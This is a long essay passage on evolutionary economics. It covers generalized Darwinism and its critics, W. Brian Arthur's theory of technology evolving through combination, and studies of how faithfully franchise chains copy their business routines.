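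Hodgson and Knudsen measure the complexity of a population of replicators by how much information it holds about its environment:

*C* = *H*ₘₐₓ − *H*(*X*)

Here *H*ₘₐₓ is the most information the replicators could hold, and *H*(*X*) is the entropy, or disorder, among the actual ones. A bread routine might have ten steps, each with one version that is right for local conditions and one that is wrong. *H*ₘₐₓ is then ten bits. If every bakery gets every step right, *H*(*X*) is 0 and *C* is 10. If the bakeries chose each step by tossing a coin, so that half of them got it right, *C* is 0.

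Suppose all the routines start out right, but whenever a new bakery copies an old one, each step has a 2% chance of switching to the other version. With no selection, each step is right in 98% of the bakeries after one round of copying, and *C* is 8.6. After ten rounds, each step is right in 83% of them and *C* is 3.5. After fifty, each step is right in 56% and *C* is 0.1. Now suppose bakeries copy the routine perfectly, but staff get 2% of the steps wrong when they carry it out. Some loaves turn out worse, but the fiftieth generation of bakeries does no worse than the first, because each generation starts from an undamaged routine.

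So errors in copying a routine accumulate, while errors in performing it need not. In simulations with simple strings of binary cells, Hodgson and Knudsen found that even low rates of copying error could stop complexity from growing, although selection reduced the damage. If this holds for firms, elaborate routines should build up only where something keeps copying accurate. Hodgson and Knudsen suggest that pressure to conform may do this in human groups. Firms would also have reason to worry more about how they train staff at a new outlet than about occasional mistakes at an existing one. But these predictions come from a model that does not simulate firms.

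Aldrich and colleagues admitted in 2008 that the programme was still clarifying its key concepts. They also said that critics could make a case against it by showing that economies are not complex population systems, or that such systems can be explained without variation, inheritance or selection. Critics could also apply the definitions rigorously to an industry and find that they learn nothing useful.

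## The case against generalized Darwinism

Ulrich Witt agrees with Hodgson and Knudsen that economic life is part of nature and has natural causes. But he denies that variation, inheritance and selection are the right terms for describing how it changes. His alternative, the continuity hypothesis, is the main rival to generalized Darwinism within evolutionary economics. It raises the awkward question for generalized Darwinists of how much of the change in an industry is due to selection.

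### Novelty that spreads without selection

Witt (2008), in *What is specific about evolutionary economics?*, holds that natural selection shaped the conditions in which human economies arose and still influences the limits within which they change. But people can learn from one another and reason, so they can change their behavior within a single generation, by processes quite unlike natural selection. The economist Christian Cordes defends the same view. For example, an inherited liking for sugar may help explain why bakeries in so many countries sell cakes, but croissants reached new towns because bakers learned to make them.

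Witt argues that biological and economic evolution are alike only in a very general way. In both, a system changes from within because new things arise in it and some of them spread. In biology they arise by mutation and the recombination of genes, and natural selection is one way they spread. In an economy they arise by invention, and they often spread through imitation that involves no selection. Suppose all the bakers in a town read about overnight dough in a trade magazine and switch to it within a year. No bakery has closed or outgrown the others, and nobody has copied the most successful shop. To explain the switch, an economist would have to find out why the article convinced the bakers.

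Price's equation offers one way to measure how much of a change is imitation of this kind and how much is selection. Hodgson and Knudsen recommend it as an empirical test for selection, because researchers can use it without knowing how the members of a population reproduce:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is 1 for a bakery that uses the overnight method and 0 for one that does not, and *w* is the factor by which the bakery's output grows. E and the bars stand for averages. The first term, selection, is positive when bakeries that use the method grow faster than the others. The second term is the change due to bakeries switching methods.

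Suppose 100 bakeries of equal size are split evenly between the two methods. Over ten years, the overnight bakeries grow by 20%, while the quick ones don't grow and 20 of them switch to the overnight method. The overnight method's share of output rises from 50% to 73%. Selection accounts for about 5 of those 23 percentage points and switching for about 18. But if a researcher counted copies of the methods instead of bakeries, each switch would add a copy of the overnight method and remove a copy of the quick one, and all 23 points would count as selection.

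So the equation cannot settle the argument until both sides agree on what to count. If every adoption of a practice counts as selection, then imitation without selection is impossible by definition, and Witt has lost only a dispute about terminology. If both sides count firms, evidence could refute his view. Even then, the second term measures only how much the bakers changed and does not explain why, which is what Witt wants economists to study.

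Stoelhorst (2008), in *Darwinian Foundations for Evolutionary Economics*, argues that economists need both approaches. I see no contradiction in that, since one is an account of where human learning came from and the other of how a population of firms changes. But they compete as research programmes, and Vromen (2008), in *Ontological issues in evolutionary economics*, describes them as "vying for hegemony".

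### What replicators add to the study of lasers

Guido Buenstorf's objection is more practical. In *How Useful Is Universal Darwinism as a Framework to Study Competition and Industrial Evolution?* (2006), he argues that concepts of selection and inheritance modelled closely on biology are of limited help in studying actual industries. He would rather build causal theories from the evidence and explain how a firm's descent, experience and learning together affect its success.

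Buenstorf's own research offers a case for testing this. *Evolution on the Shoulders of Giants* (Buenstorf, 2005) followed the German laser industry over 40 years. New firms kept entering, there was no shakeout, and early entrants had no lasting advantage. But companies founded by people from existing laser firms performed systematically better than start-ups from universities.

In Hodgson and Knudsen's terms, a laser company is an interactor and its routines are replicators. Those labels do not explain why the spin-offs did better. Their founders may have brought production routines with them, known the customers, or been better managers. To find out, a researcher would have to learn what the founders did in their old jobs and what they did differently in their new ones, and could do so without either term.

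Aldrich and colleagues reply to such critics that they offer an overarching framework within which others can develop explanations for particular fields. That doesn't meet Buenstorf's point, because he can develop the explanation without it. A better answer would be that thinking about inheritance suggests a test. If routines explain how well spin-offs perform, spin-offs should resemble their parent firms more than they resemble other laser firms, and those that kept most of the parent's routines should do best. If the founders' general ability explains it, neither need be true. However, this test requires only the ordinary idea of heredity, not a theory that also covers biological evolution.

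### Principles that Darwin's opponents accepted

In 2011 the historians of biology Georgy Levit and Uwe Hossfeld joined Witt in arguing that variation, inheritance and selection are not distinctively Darwinian. In the early twentieth century Darwin's theory had three main rivals. Neo-Lamarckians believed that organisms pass on acquired traits. Supporters of orthogenesis believed that organisms tend to vary in particular directions, so selection has little effect. Saltationists believed that new body plans appear in sudden leaps. All three schools could accept variation and inheritance, and most of their members gave selection some role. They disagreed with Darwinians about where variation comes from, how large it is and what organisms inherit. It took decades of work in genetics and other fields to defeat these rival theories.

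If so, finding variation, inheritance and selection in an industry does not settle any of the questions the biologists were arguing about. New kinds of bread might come from small copying mistakes, from a steady drift towards whiter flour, or from one engineer's invention of factory baking. The three principles fit all of these cases, although each case would produce a very different history.

Levit, Hossfeld and Witt also object that generalized Darwinists start from general principles and then look for economic facts to fit them, whereas biologists reached their principles by trying to make sense of many specific findings. Starting from the principles can bias what researchers notice. Suppose a baker and a miller spend a year developing a new flour together, each altering what the other proposes. Someone looking for variants and then for selection among them will have to impose two separate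 stages on a continuous exchange.

Part of this criticism concerns a label. Hodgson and Knudsen never said that the three principles exclude Lamarckian inheritance, and they have always said that the principles need additions. Replying to another critic, they even cite Max Weber's view that the most general laws are the least valuable for explaining a particular event. They therefore propose building "conceptual ladders" from general principles down to specific ones. The best example is their argument that errors in copying a routine do more lasting harm than errors in performing it. This is a definite prediction, so calling the programme empty goes too far. But the prediction depends on their theory of generative replicators and does not follow from the three principles alone.

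A theory that starts from general principles can still be true. Fisher and the other founders of population genetics worked out much of their subject mathematically, but they started from Mendel's laws of heredity, which are far more specific than the statement that offspring resemble their parents. Economists have no equivalent laws for routines.

### Populations defined so that they cannot evolve

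The philosopher Thomas Reydon and his co-author Markus Scholz first aimed their criticism at organisational ecology, a research programme that tries to explain why there are so many kinds of organisation. Michael Hannan and John Freeman, who developed it from the 1970s, argued that organisations find it hard to change their basic structure, so the mix of kinds depends mainly on which organisations people start and which ones fail.

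Organisational ecologists define a population as all the organisations that share a certain form. Suppose the form is a shop that makes its own dough and bakes it. A bakery that starts baking frozen dough from a factory then drops out of the population. If every bakery did the same, the population would have vanished rather than evolved. Biologists avoid this problem because they define populations by mating and descent, so an animal can belong to one even if it looks unlike its distant ancestors. Scholz and Reydon (2013), in *On the Explanatory Power of Generalized Darwinism*, raise the same objection to the work of Hodgson and his collaborators. They add that it is unclear what generalized Darwinists want to explain, since the variety of firms, their fit with their surroundings and the pace of change are separate questions.

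Dollimore (2013), in *Untangling the Conceptual Issues*, concedes that a population defined by a fixed form cannot evolve, but she thinks this makes organisational ecology incomplete rather than incompatible with Darwinism. She proposes to supply the missing account of inheritance by treating routines as replicators and firms as interactors, so that researchers can define populations by descent. Reydon and Scholz (2014), in *Darwinism and Organizational Ecology*, accept that routines might be replicators, but they say firms do not have offspring that closely resemble them, or any offspring at all. They also see no reason why a routine should pass mainly to firms of the same kind.

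Dollimore's reply, also titled *Darwinism and Organizational Ecology* (2013), appeared online before their article reached print. She points to spin-offs, whose founders take routines with them from an old employer, and to franchises, whose owners follow the parent company's formula closely. These two examples refute the claim that firms have no offspring. Her third example, that mergers are a kind of mating, is weaker because a merger leaves one firm rather than two parents and their offspring.

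However, spin-offs do not show that all the firms in an industry are linked by descent. In the laser industry Buenstorf studied, the university start-ups had no parent among the laser firms. A bird population can still evolve if a few birds join it from elsewhere, but if most of each generation did so, selection among the residents would have little lasting effect. The same is true of firms. The objection therefore depends on how many new firms descend from existing ones and how closely they resemble their parents. Reydon and Scholz leave room for such an answer, since they say a remedy is possible in principle but nobody has yet provided it.

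### Whether the replicator is out of date

Other critics accept that social evolution may be Darwinian but reject the replicator. In a 2011 review of *Darwin's Conjecture*, Matt Gers called Hodgson and Knudsen's generative replicator "overqualified" for its role. He proposed starting from Godfrey-Smith's broader concept of a reproducer and grading kinds of inheritance. On such a scale, a new bakery that keeps half of its founder's old methods would count as a weaker case of inheritance than one that keeps nearly all of them.

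Hodgson and Knudsen accept much of this. They agree that replicators must have evolved from something simpler, so evolution cannot always need them. They say replication in the broad sense, without the generative mechanism, comes close to what Godfrey-Smith means by reproduction. But Gers wants the most general principles possible, while they want principles just general enough to cover both nature and society. They keep the narrower concept of generative replication because they hope to explain how institutions and technologies became so complex within a few thousand years, and believe only generative replicators allow complexity to grow without limit.

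This is a good answer, because Gers can grade the whole range while they study the top of it. They see no great difficulty in combining the two schemes, "apart from issues related to marketing". They now defend the replicator as an information mechanism and not a thing, which is awkward because in 2007 they required a generative replicator to be a material entity.

Tang (2017), in *Toward Generalized Evolutionism*, argues that biology itself has outgrown the division into replicators and interactors. He relies on three findings:

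- Diet or stress can change the chemical marks that control an organism's genes, and some of these changes pass to its offspring although the DNA sequence stays the same.
- Prions, which are misfolded proteins, can make other proteins misfold and so pass a trait on without any copying of DNA.
- Beavers leave dams to their young, and the dams affect which later beavers thrive, though no beaver carries the dam inside it and nobody has copied it.

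A bakery can inherit something the way beavers do. If a new tenant takes over a shop with a large brick oven, the oven will suit some kinds of bread better than others, whatever the tenant learned elsewhere.

Hodgson and Knudsen had conceded much of this six years earlier. Their definition of generative replicators excludes prions, nests and burrows, but they don't deny that such things matter in evolution. New forms of inheritance may even help their case, since Hull argued that biology is already too varied for any narrow principle. Tang's criticism works better against a stronger claim in *Darwin's Conjecture*, that there is "no known alternative to Darwinism as a general framework". His own alternative, generalized evolutionism, allows for Darwinian, Lamarckian and other processes. But because it admits more processes, it rules out even less, so it is more open to the charge of emptiness.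 Tang credits it with a 1939 book by the sociologist Norbert Elias, who evidently didn't use the name.

Tang's most useful suggestion is that Lamarck's sequence may be more powerful in society than Darwin's. In Darwin's theory, variation comes first and selection follows, whereas in Lamarck's, the demands of the environment come first and prompt suitable variations. A baker who loses customers to a rival's sourdough and then develops her own is following Lamarck's sequence. The difference matters because it affects how many failures an industry must go through before it finds something better.

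### What evidence could decide

The dispute is still open. *Evolutionary Thinking Across Disciplines*, a 2023 volume that Reydon co-edited, is subtitled *Problems and Perspectives in Generalized Darwinism*. Supporters still apply the framework. Brette and Chassagnon, for example, treat a firm's business model as a generative replicator that the firm hosts. This adds business models to the candidate replicators, alongside habits, routines and ideas, but it won't persuade critics such as Buenstorf unless it leads to a finding that Brette and Chassagnon could not have reached without it.

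Some of the disagreement is about words. No study of bakeries could show whether imitation ought to count as selection, whether an improved recipe that apprentices learn deserves the name Darwinian, or whether "reproducer" is a better term than "replicator". Scholz and Reydon are right that whether evolution in a strict sense occurs outside biology is an empirical matter, but only once the parties have fixed what they mean by it. They place the burden of proof on those who say that it does. Four questions would then be worth the trouble of collecting evidence:

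- When an industry improves, how much of the gain comes from better firms taking business from worse ones, and how much from firms that change themselves? If nearly all of it comes from the latter, Witt is right about what economists should study.
- What share of new firms come out of existing firms in the same industry, and do they resemble their parents more than they resemble the rest of the industry? Low figures would support Reydon and Scholz.
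- Do elaborate routines build up only where people copy them accurately? Hodgson and Knudsen's theory of complexity would be in trouble if they also flourished where copying was poor.
- How often do the variants that people design to solve a problem succeed, compared with those that arise by accident? The larger the difference, the less of the result is left for later selection to explain.

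## Technologies as combinations of earlier technologies

In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), the economist W. Brian Arthur argues that technologies evolve, but not mainly in the way Darwin described. He accepts that every technology descends from earlier ones, but he thinks inventors create radically new ones by combining existing technologies, rather than through a long series of small changes. If he is right, inventors do much to shape new technologies before customers can choose between them.

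### Parts, purposes and effects

*The structure of invention* (Arthur, 2007) defines a technology as a means to fulfil a human purpose, so the word covers methods as well as machines. Every technology uses a reliable effect. For example, air pressure falls with altitude, whether or not anyone uses it. Arthur calls the idea of using this effect to measure height a principle.

Most technologies also have parts, and each part is itself a technology because it has its own job. A jet engine takes in air, compresses it and burns fuel in it. The hot gas spins a turbine, which drives the compressor, and then rushes out of the back and pushes the aircraft forward. The compressor contains one system that adjusts the angle of its vanes and another that stops air from surging backwards. The turbine has a system that cools its blades. According to Arthur, such hierarchies can be five or six layers deep.

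Arthur counts a technology as radically new if it achieves its purpose by a principle nobody had used for that purpose before. By this test, James Watt's steam engine was only an improvement, because it added a separate condenser to Thomas Newcomen's engine but worked on the same principle. The jet engine was radically new, because earlier aircraft engines used pistons to turn a propeller. Arthur adds that an improvement can matter more to the economy than an invention.

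### From the piston engine to the jet

In the 1920s, aircraft designers realised that planes could fly faster in the thin air at high altitudes. But piston engines had trouble drawing in enough oxygen there, even with superchargers to force in more air, and propellers had less air to push against. The British engineer Frank Whittle wanted a light, efficient engine that would work in thin air, preferably without a propeller. In 1929 he considered rockets, a rotating nozzle, a turbine that turned a propeller, and a piston engine that drove a fan inside a duct to produce a jet of air. He borrowed all of these from devices with other uses. Then he thought of keeping the jet but replacing the piston engine with a turbine. The compressor would have to compress the air much more, but the engine would need no pistons or propeller.

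Building the jet engine raised new problems. Combustion chambers overheated and buckled, soot clogged the tubes that vaporised the fuel, and some of the gas came out hotter than the rest. Whittle solved these problems by pushing standard engineering further. Arthur calls invention recursive because each solution raises smaller problems, until the inventor reaches ones that existing parts can solve.

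In *Does Technology Evolve?*, Arthur (2009) contrasts the combination of earlier technologies with the evolution of Darwin's finches, whose beaks change gradually until a new species forms. A series of small changes to a piston engine doesn't lead to a jet engine, because making a cylinder slightly more like a turbine only makes it a worse cylinder.

Whittle's route was less abrupt than this suggests. The piston engine with a ducted fan was a halfway design that existed only on paper, and he got from there to the jet by changing one major part. A supercharger is a compressor, so the jet's predecessor already had a version of one of the jet's main components. Arthur takes the details about Whittle from a book by the historian Edward Constant, who is also one of two writers he cites for the view that new technologies come from variation and selection. I think Arthur and Constant can both be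 right. The engine as a whole was a leap, but it was possible only because engineers had already been improving compressors and turbines for other purposes.

Arthur agrees that Darwinian change takes over once a technology exists. In *Where Darwin doesn't fit*, he gives the helicopter and the mobile phone as examples. Jet engines were fairly simple at first, but modern ones have tens of thousands of parts.

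People also have to discover new effects and find ways to use them, because rearranging existing parts could not by itself lead from flint tools to hospital scanners. In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, but it became a usable drug only 13 years later, after a team of biochemists at Oxford used existing methods to isolate and purify the active substance. Arthur, in *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, counts such methods among penicillin's parents. He admits that deciding which ones count is partly "a matter of taste", which makes it hard to draw a family tree of technologies.

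### Logic circuits that built on one another

Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, tested whether combining very simple technologies could produce complicated ones. The technologies in their simulation are logic circuits, which turn one set of ones and zeros into another by a fixed rule. Most runs began with a single component, a NAND gate, which outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 1. The program also had a list of needs for circuits to meet, such as adding two numbers or checking whether they are equal.

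At each step, the program chooses up to twelve components at random and wires them together at random. It keeps the resulting circuit if it comes closer to meeting a need than any existing circuit, or if it does the same job as an existing one at lower cost, which depends on the number of components. The new circuit replaces the old one, including wherever the old one is part of another circuit, and can itself be used as a component.

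Within 250,000 steps, the program had produced circuits that could compare two 4-bit numbers, add two 4-bit numbers, or combine eight inputs in a single logical operation, though no single run produced them all. In *An Experiment in Evolution*, Arthur describes long periods in which little happened, followed by bursts of progress. In one case, a circuit called a full adder appeared after about 32,000 steps, and circuits that add 2-, 3- and 4-bit numbers followed quickly.

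A full adder adds two binary digits and the digit carried from the previous column. It is important as a component of larger circuits such as the 8-bit adder, which adds two eight-digit binary numbers. More than 10^177,554 functions have the same number of inputs and outputs as the 8-bit adder, so random wiring has practically no chance of producing the right one. The usual design takes about 70 NAND gates, many more than the program can wire together in one step, but the same circuit can be built from only eight full adders connected in a chain.

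The program could keep a full adder only because the list included a need for one. Arthur and Polak tried a shorter list of needs that they thought useful for building adders, and the program produced an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. When they removed the full adder from that list, the program failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. With the complete list, which sent the search in many directions, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to produce a 4-bit adder. Arthur's later accounts for general readers report the 8-bit adder but not the shorter list.

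The program also built on partial successes. It kept a circuit that got two of the three digits of a 2-bit sum right, and later added parts that corrected the third. The order of discovery also affected which components later circuits used. In some runs the circuit for "if A then B" appeared before the simpler circuit for "not", and many other circuits came to depend on it until simpler components replaced it.

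The simulation works well only when solutions to simple needs are useful parts of solutions to harder ones. Large adders, for example, repeat the pattern of small ones. When Arthur and Polak replaced the intermediate needs with random functions of the same size, the simulation did worse. Some human needs do build on one another, as radar built on radio, but the simulation cannot show how many do.

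### Two centuries of US patents

*Invention as a combinatorial process* (Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, 2015) looked for evidence of combination in the records of several million US patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners label what is new in each invention with one or more of about 160,000 technology codes. A patent for a steam oven, for instance, might have one code for ovens and another for steam valves. If no earlier patent had exactly those two codes, the patent would count as a new combination. A later patent with the same pair would count as reuse.

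Over the whole period, 77% of patents had at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, compared with about 12% now. Youn and colleagues found that about 60% of patents introduced a new combination and about 40% reused an old one, and that this balance hardly changed in almost 200 years.

The numbers of codes, combinations and patents grew together until about 1870, when growth in codes slowed sharply. About 150,000 codes existed by the late nineteenth century, and inventors added only around 10,000 more in the next hundred years or so. Youn and colleagues conclude that invention now comes almost entirely from combining existing technologies.

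The slowdown may be smaller than it looks, because examiners apply new codes to old patents. Suppose they decided in 1950 to divide ovens into ten kinds, and patents from the 1860s already covered all ten. The records would then show ten new technologies in the 1860s and none in 1950. Recoding would not affect the finding that most patents combine several codes, but it makes me doubt that people had discovered nearly all the basic ingredients of modern technology before the first aeroplanes.

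A new combination need not be surprising either. In about half of recent patents with several codes, all the codes belong to one broad class of technology. Even in the famous patent on recombinant DNA, a method of joining genetic material from different sources, 20 of the 24 codes come from a single class. Old components seldom disappear. Inventors who applied for patents from 2000 onwards used 89% of all the codes, including some that look obsolete.

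### Why growth by combination starts slowly

If new technologies become ingredients for others, technologies should accumulate faster over time. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019) modelled this process in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*. In their model, any item or group of items can give rise to a new item at any moment, though larger groups are less likely to do so. Items can also disappear.

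In the simplest version nothing disappears, and the rate at which new items appear when there are already *n* is:

*λ*ₙ = *P*[(1 + *α*)ⁿ − 1]

*α* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as groups get larger, and *P* scales the whole rate. Importantly, *n* is an exponent. Ten items can form 1,023 groups, counting single items, and each extra item roughly doubles that number. Most groups produce nothing, but eventually there are so many that new items arrive constantly.

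Steel and colleagues give an example that starts with ten items, with *α* = 0.01 and *P* = 1. The first new item takes nearly 10 units of time to appear on average. Once there are 100 items, the average wait for the next is about 0.6 units, and with 500 it is about 0.007. The waits shrink so fast that the number of items reaches infinity after about 242 units on average, and about 195 of those units pass before there are 100 items. If each new item could come from only one existing item, growth would be exponential, and there would be about 112 items after 242 units.

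When items can disappear, they may all die out during the slow phase. In ten simulated runs with a disappearance rate of 1% per unit of time, the number of items exploded in seven runs, and the items died out in the other three. Either outcome was possible until there were around 100 items, after which an explosion soon followed.

Steel and colleagues suggest that human history has followed this pattern. There were perhaps a dozen kinds of stone tool 2.6 million years ago, several hundred by the time of the Cro-Magnons and thousands in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago. Today there are billions of different goods. World output has followed a similar curve over the past 2,000 years. But they did not fit the model to these figures, and they acknowledge that outside changes such as mass production and better transport could also have raised the rate of innovation.

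The patent records count somewhat against the model, because patents have grown roughly exponentially, which is slower than it predicts. I suspect this is because the model assumes that attempts grow as fast as the number of possible combinations, but there are only so many inventors, and each can try only so many ideas. Youn and colleagues found that people have used a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of codes, and that the gap between the used and possible combinations has widened.

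### What selection still has to do

Darwinians can reply that biology has combination too. Bickhard and Campbell list both recombination and mutation as sources of biological adaptations. *The virtue of innovation* (Kell and Lurie-Luke, 2015) likens incremental innovations to mutation and disruptive ones to recombination.

In 2009 Arthur described combination in biology as "present but rare". This can be true even though sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation, because the shuffling mostly chooses between versions of the same genes, much as developers might average the weights of two similar AI models. Whittle, by contrast, joined different kinds of machine to make a third. A closer biological parallel to his work is the origin of complex cells, which arose when one simple cell came to live inside another. Arthur gave this example himself in 2009, and in *Technology and Combinatorial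 Evolution* (2016) he lists biology's major transitions among the cases of combinatorial evolution, so he does not treat the process as unique to technology.

The other part of the reply is that selection still has to determine which combinations last. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, developed several ways of separating uranium isotopes because none was clearly workable at the start. The logic-circuit simulation also depends heavily on selection. The program combines parts at random and keeps whatever performs better, and complicated circuits stopped appearing when Arthur and Polak no longer rewarded the simpler ones. They compare this with work by the biologist Richard Lenski and colleagues, who found that complex features evolve only if simpler functions are useful first. So the simulation is good evidence that combination is powerful but no evidence against Darwin,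 and its random search is, if anything, more Darwinian than Whittle's.

The remaining disagreement is about how much inventors achieve before selection begins. Arthur's position resembles that of the saltationists, biologists who believed evolution made sudden leaps. Generalized Darwinists can accept it because their principles allow for leaps as well as small steps, but for the same reason those principles do little to explain why the jet engine appeared when it did. Arthur's account of the available parts and the problem of thin air explains that better. To explain why jets then replaced propellers on most long routes, we would need to know why airlines preferred them.

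Neither side has the evidence to say how much selection contributes overall. The inventions Arthur describes at length are successes, and we cannot judge inventors' foresight from successes alone, just as we cannot judge a firm by its survival without knowing how many others failed. Patents do not settle the question either. They leave out most abandoned ideas, and Youn and colleagues point out that patent codes do not indicate an invention's quality. A better test would count the combinations that inventors tried and abandoned. If there were hundreds of failures for every success like the jet engine, selection would deserve more credit than Arthur gives it.

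Arthur's argument is also limited to things people design. He accepts that trading arrangements and legal systems can emerge through variation and selection, because nobody sets out to invent them. Business routines can arise either way. A bakery's owner may plan a new morning schedule using ideas from two other shops, or the schedule may develop from what the staff happen to do.

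## Are business routines copied faithfully?

Selection can improve an industry's routines only if new copies resemble the old ones. Anyone who opens a second bakery can easily buy the same oven and flour. The routine is harder to copy because it works as the organisation's memory, and no single employee knows all of it.

### Why copying is hard

Much of a routine is tacit knowledge, such as a baker's feel for dough, which people can use but can't fully put into words. A new baker usually has to learn it by working beside an experienced one. The causes of success may also be unclear, which management scholars call causal ambiguity. Customers may come for the crust, the early opening hours or the friendly woman at the till, and an owner who doesn't know the reason has to copy everything or guess.

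The parts of a routine also depend on one another. Overnight dough needs a cold room and a baker who starts at four in the morning. A shop that copies the dough but keeps its old shifts may bake worse bread than before.

In *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (1996), the management scholar Gabriel Szulanski studied 122 transfers of practices within eight companies. He found that the main obstacles to copying were causal ambiguity (uncertainty about why a practice works), poor relations between the two units, and recipients who lacked the background to use what they were told. These mattered more than staff's unwillingness to share what they knew or take advice.

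The more elements a routine has, the less likely it is to be copied exactly. If a bakery's routine has twelve elements, and a new shop copies each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of an exact copy is 0.95¹², or 54%. The average copy still has 11.4 of the twelve elements right. The effect of the errors depends on how closely the elements are linked. If each error costs 2% of sales, the average shop loses a little over 1%, but if any error ruins the bread, 46% of new shops fail.

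Complexity can still help a firm, because it makes copying even harder for rivals. The strategy scholar Jan Rivkin argued in *Replication Without Imitation at Moderate Complexity* (2001) that a firm's advantage over its imitators is greatest when its routine is moderately complex. Suppose the firm copies each element correctly 95% of the time, and a rival, who can't see inside the shop, 80% of the time. With two elements, the firm makes an exact copy 90% of the time and the rival 64%. With twelve, the figures are 54% and 7%. With sixty, the firm succeeds only 5% of the time and the rival practically never, so neither can expand by exact copying.

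### Templates and the replication dilemma

Some companies make copying their whole strategy. Winter and Szulanski (2001), in *Replication as Strategy*, reported that such companies were active in over 60 industries. In their account, a company first experiments until it has a business model that works, then stops changing the model and reproduces it on a large scale. They objected to the common view that these companies just repeat a simple formula.

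Ideally, a company replicating its business reproduces what Winter and Szulanski call the "Arrow core": the knowledge of which features are worth copying and how to recreate them elsewhere. The economist Kenneth Arrow had pointed out that using information does not use it up, so a company can apply the knowledge behind one good shop in many others. But because of causal ambiguity (uncertainty about which features make the business succeed), the company can only estimate what belongs in the core. It therefore also relies on a template, such as one successful outlet, which contains the useful features along with the useless ones.

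A template also stops errors from piling up. Suppose each new bakery copied the one opened just before it, again with 95% accuracy per element. After ten rounds, each element would have only a 60% chance of having survived intact, and the latest shop would match the original on about seven elements out of twelve. If all ten new shops copied the original directly, they would match it on more than eleven, on average.

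Winter and Szulanski's "replication dilemma" is the choice between copying the template exactly and changing it. Luciana D'Adderio sets out the case for each side in *The Replication Dilemma Unravelled* (2014). An exact copy makes faults easier to trace, because staff can compare it with an original that works. If a new bakery's bread is bad and it has changed only one thing, staff can start by checking that change, but if it has changed five, the fault may lie in any of 31 combinations of them. But a company that forbids changes also prevents improvements. Its product may not suit local customers, and local staff may resent being told to ignore what they know.

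### Franchise outlets that departed from the plan

The best-known test of exact copying used a US franchise chain that sold photocopying, office supplies and other services, mainly to small and home offices. *Reproducing Knowledge* (Winter, Szulanski and colleagues, 2012) examined whether departing from the chain's template affected an outlet's chances of survival. An earlier version of the study, described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success*, covered nearly 2,500 outlets that opened between 1991 and 2001. Of these, 111 closed in that period, after 3.4 years on average.

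Headquarters recommended 12 products and services and a share of sales for each, from 36% for the most important to 2% for the least. The researchers compared this mix with what each outlet sold, allowing for its size, past growth, changes of owner and local competition. A departure of one standard deviation from the recommended mix roughly doubled an outlet's risk of failure, as did a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of revenue from products not on the list.

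Fewer than one outlet in twenty closed, so most of those that departed from the plan stayed in business even at double the risk. It is also unclear whether departing from the plan caused outlets to close. An outlet's sales mix depends on its customers as well as its owner, and an owner whose photocopying business is failing may start selling greeting cards to stay open. Allowing for past growth reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The researchers also had no figures for costs, so they couldn't measure profits. Some owners may have accepted a higher risk of closing for a better income.

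In *Growing through copying*, Szulanski and Jensen (2008) studied how a franchise spread to 23 countries. In each country, a master licensee bought the right to build a network of outlets and received a plan for doing so. According to BYU News' *When innovation hurts*, the company was Mail Boxes Etc., and its plan had 335 steps spread over 52 weeks. The average licensee followed about half of them. Following another 33 steps was associated with 20 more stores over eight years, and following the whole plan was associated with 163 more than average. After eight years the effect faded, and adapting to the local market became more important.

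These figures do not lie on a straight line. At 20 stores for each extra tenth of the plan, going from half of it to all of it should add about 100 stores, but the increase is 163. The steps may be worth more together than separately, as they would be if they depended on one another, but 23 countries are too few to be sure.

Two of the licensees had similar doubts about the plan but handled them differently. The Austrian licensee thought his market was too unlike the American one, so he looked for more educated franchisees who could innovate. They wanted higher returns than the business could provide, and growth slowed. The Canadian licensee copied the plan exactly for four years before adapting it, and his network became the company's second largest. But Austria may have been a harder market, and licensees who follow plans carefully may also be better managers in other ways.

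Ringov, Asija and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Demands, Attention, and Organizational Learning*, measured fidelity monthly at all 2,444 outlets that a US chain opened between 1991 and 2000, making 144,631 observations. The chain required 13 products and services. Outlets lacked 0.98 of them on average, so they offered about 92% of the list. Most outlets (2,014) offered the whole list at some point, but many later dropped part of it. Ringov and colleagues estimated that offering less than the full list cut an outlet's sales by 5.5%. Much of that drop could simply be lost sales of the missing products, since even the least important product in the earlier study was supposed to bring in 2% of sales.

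Ringov and colleagues mainly asked whether opening new outlets weakened control over existing ones. The chain had 72 area managers, who both recruited new franchisees and inspected the outlets already open. Each additional outlet that a manager opened in a month was associated with 0.005 more missing required products per outlet in the area. In an average area of 41 outlets, that is one more missing product for every five openings. To separate cause from coincidence, the researchers then used the pace of openings elsewhere in the chain to predict the pace in each area. The estimated effect was 17 times as large, at between three and four missing products per opening. The direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The effect also appeared among outlets that had once offered every required product, so fast growth seems to have eroded established routines as well as delaying new ones.

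The chain in this study is almost certainly the one in *Reproducing Knowledge*. In both studies, the chain had outlets in all 50 states, sold the same services to the same kinds of customer and opened almost the same number of outlets in the same decade. Szulanski and Ringov also worked on both. Neither study names its chain, but the description fits Mail Boxes Etc. If that is the chain, all three franchise studies concern one company, and they support one another less than three independent studies would. A chain with a more varied product or a weaker original model might do better by adapting sooner.

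All the franchise studies also measure what is easiest to count. For example, recording that an outlet offers photocopying doesn't show whether it does it well. Ringov and colleagues admit that a product list is a coarse measure of the routines behind it, and it captures least of the tacit part, which is the hardest to copy.

### What weaving firms near Mumbai kept

Franchisees decide how closely to follow a plan, so those who follow it may differ from the rest in other ways. A randomised trial in India avoided this problem. From 2008 to 2010, consultants tried to get weaving firms near Mumbai to adopt 38 standard management practices, such as recording quality defects and maintaining looms before they broke. The trial involved 28 plants in 17 firms. All the plants in the experiment received a month of diagnosis and advice, but only those in the treatment group received four more months of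 help putting the advice into practice.

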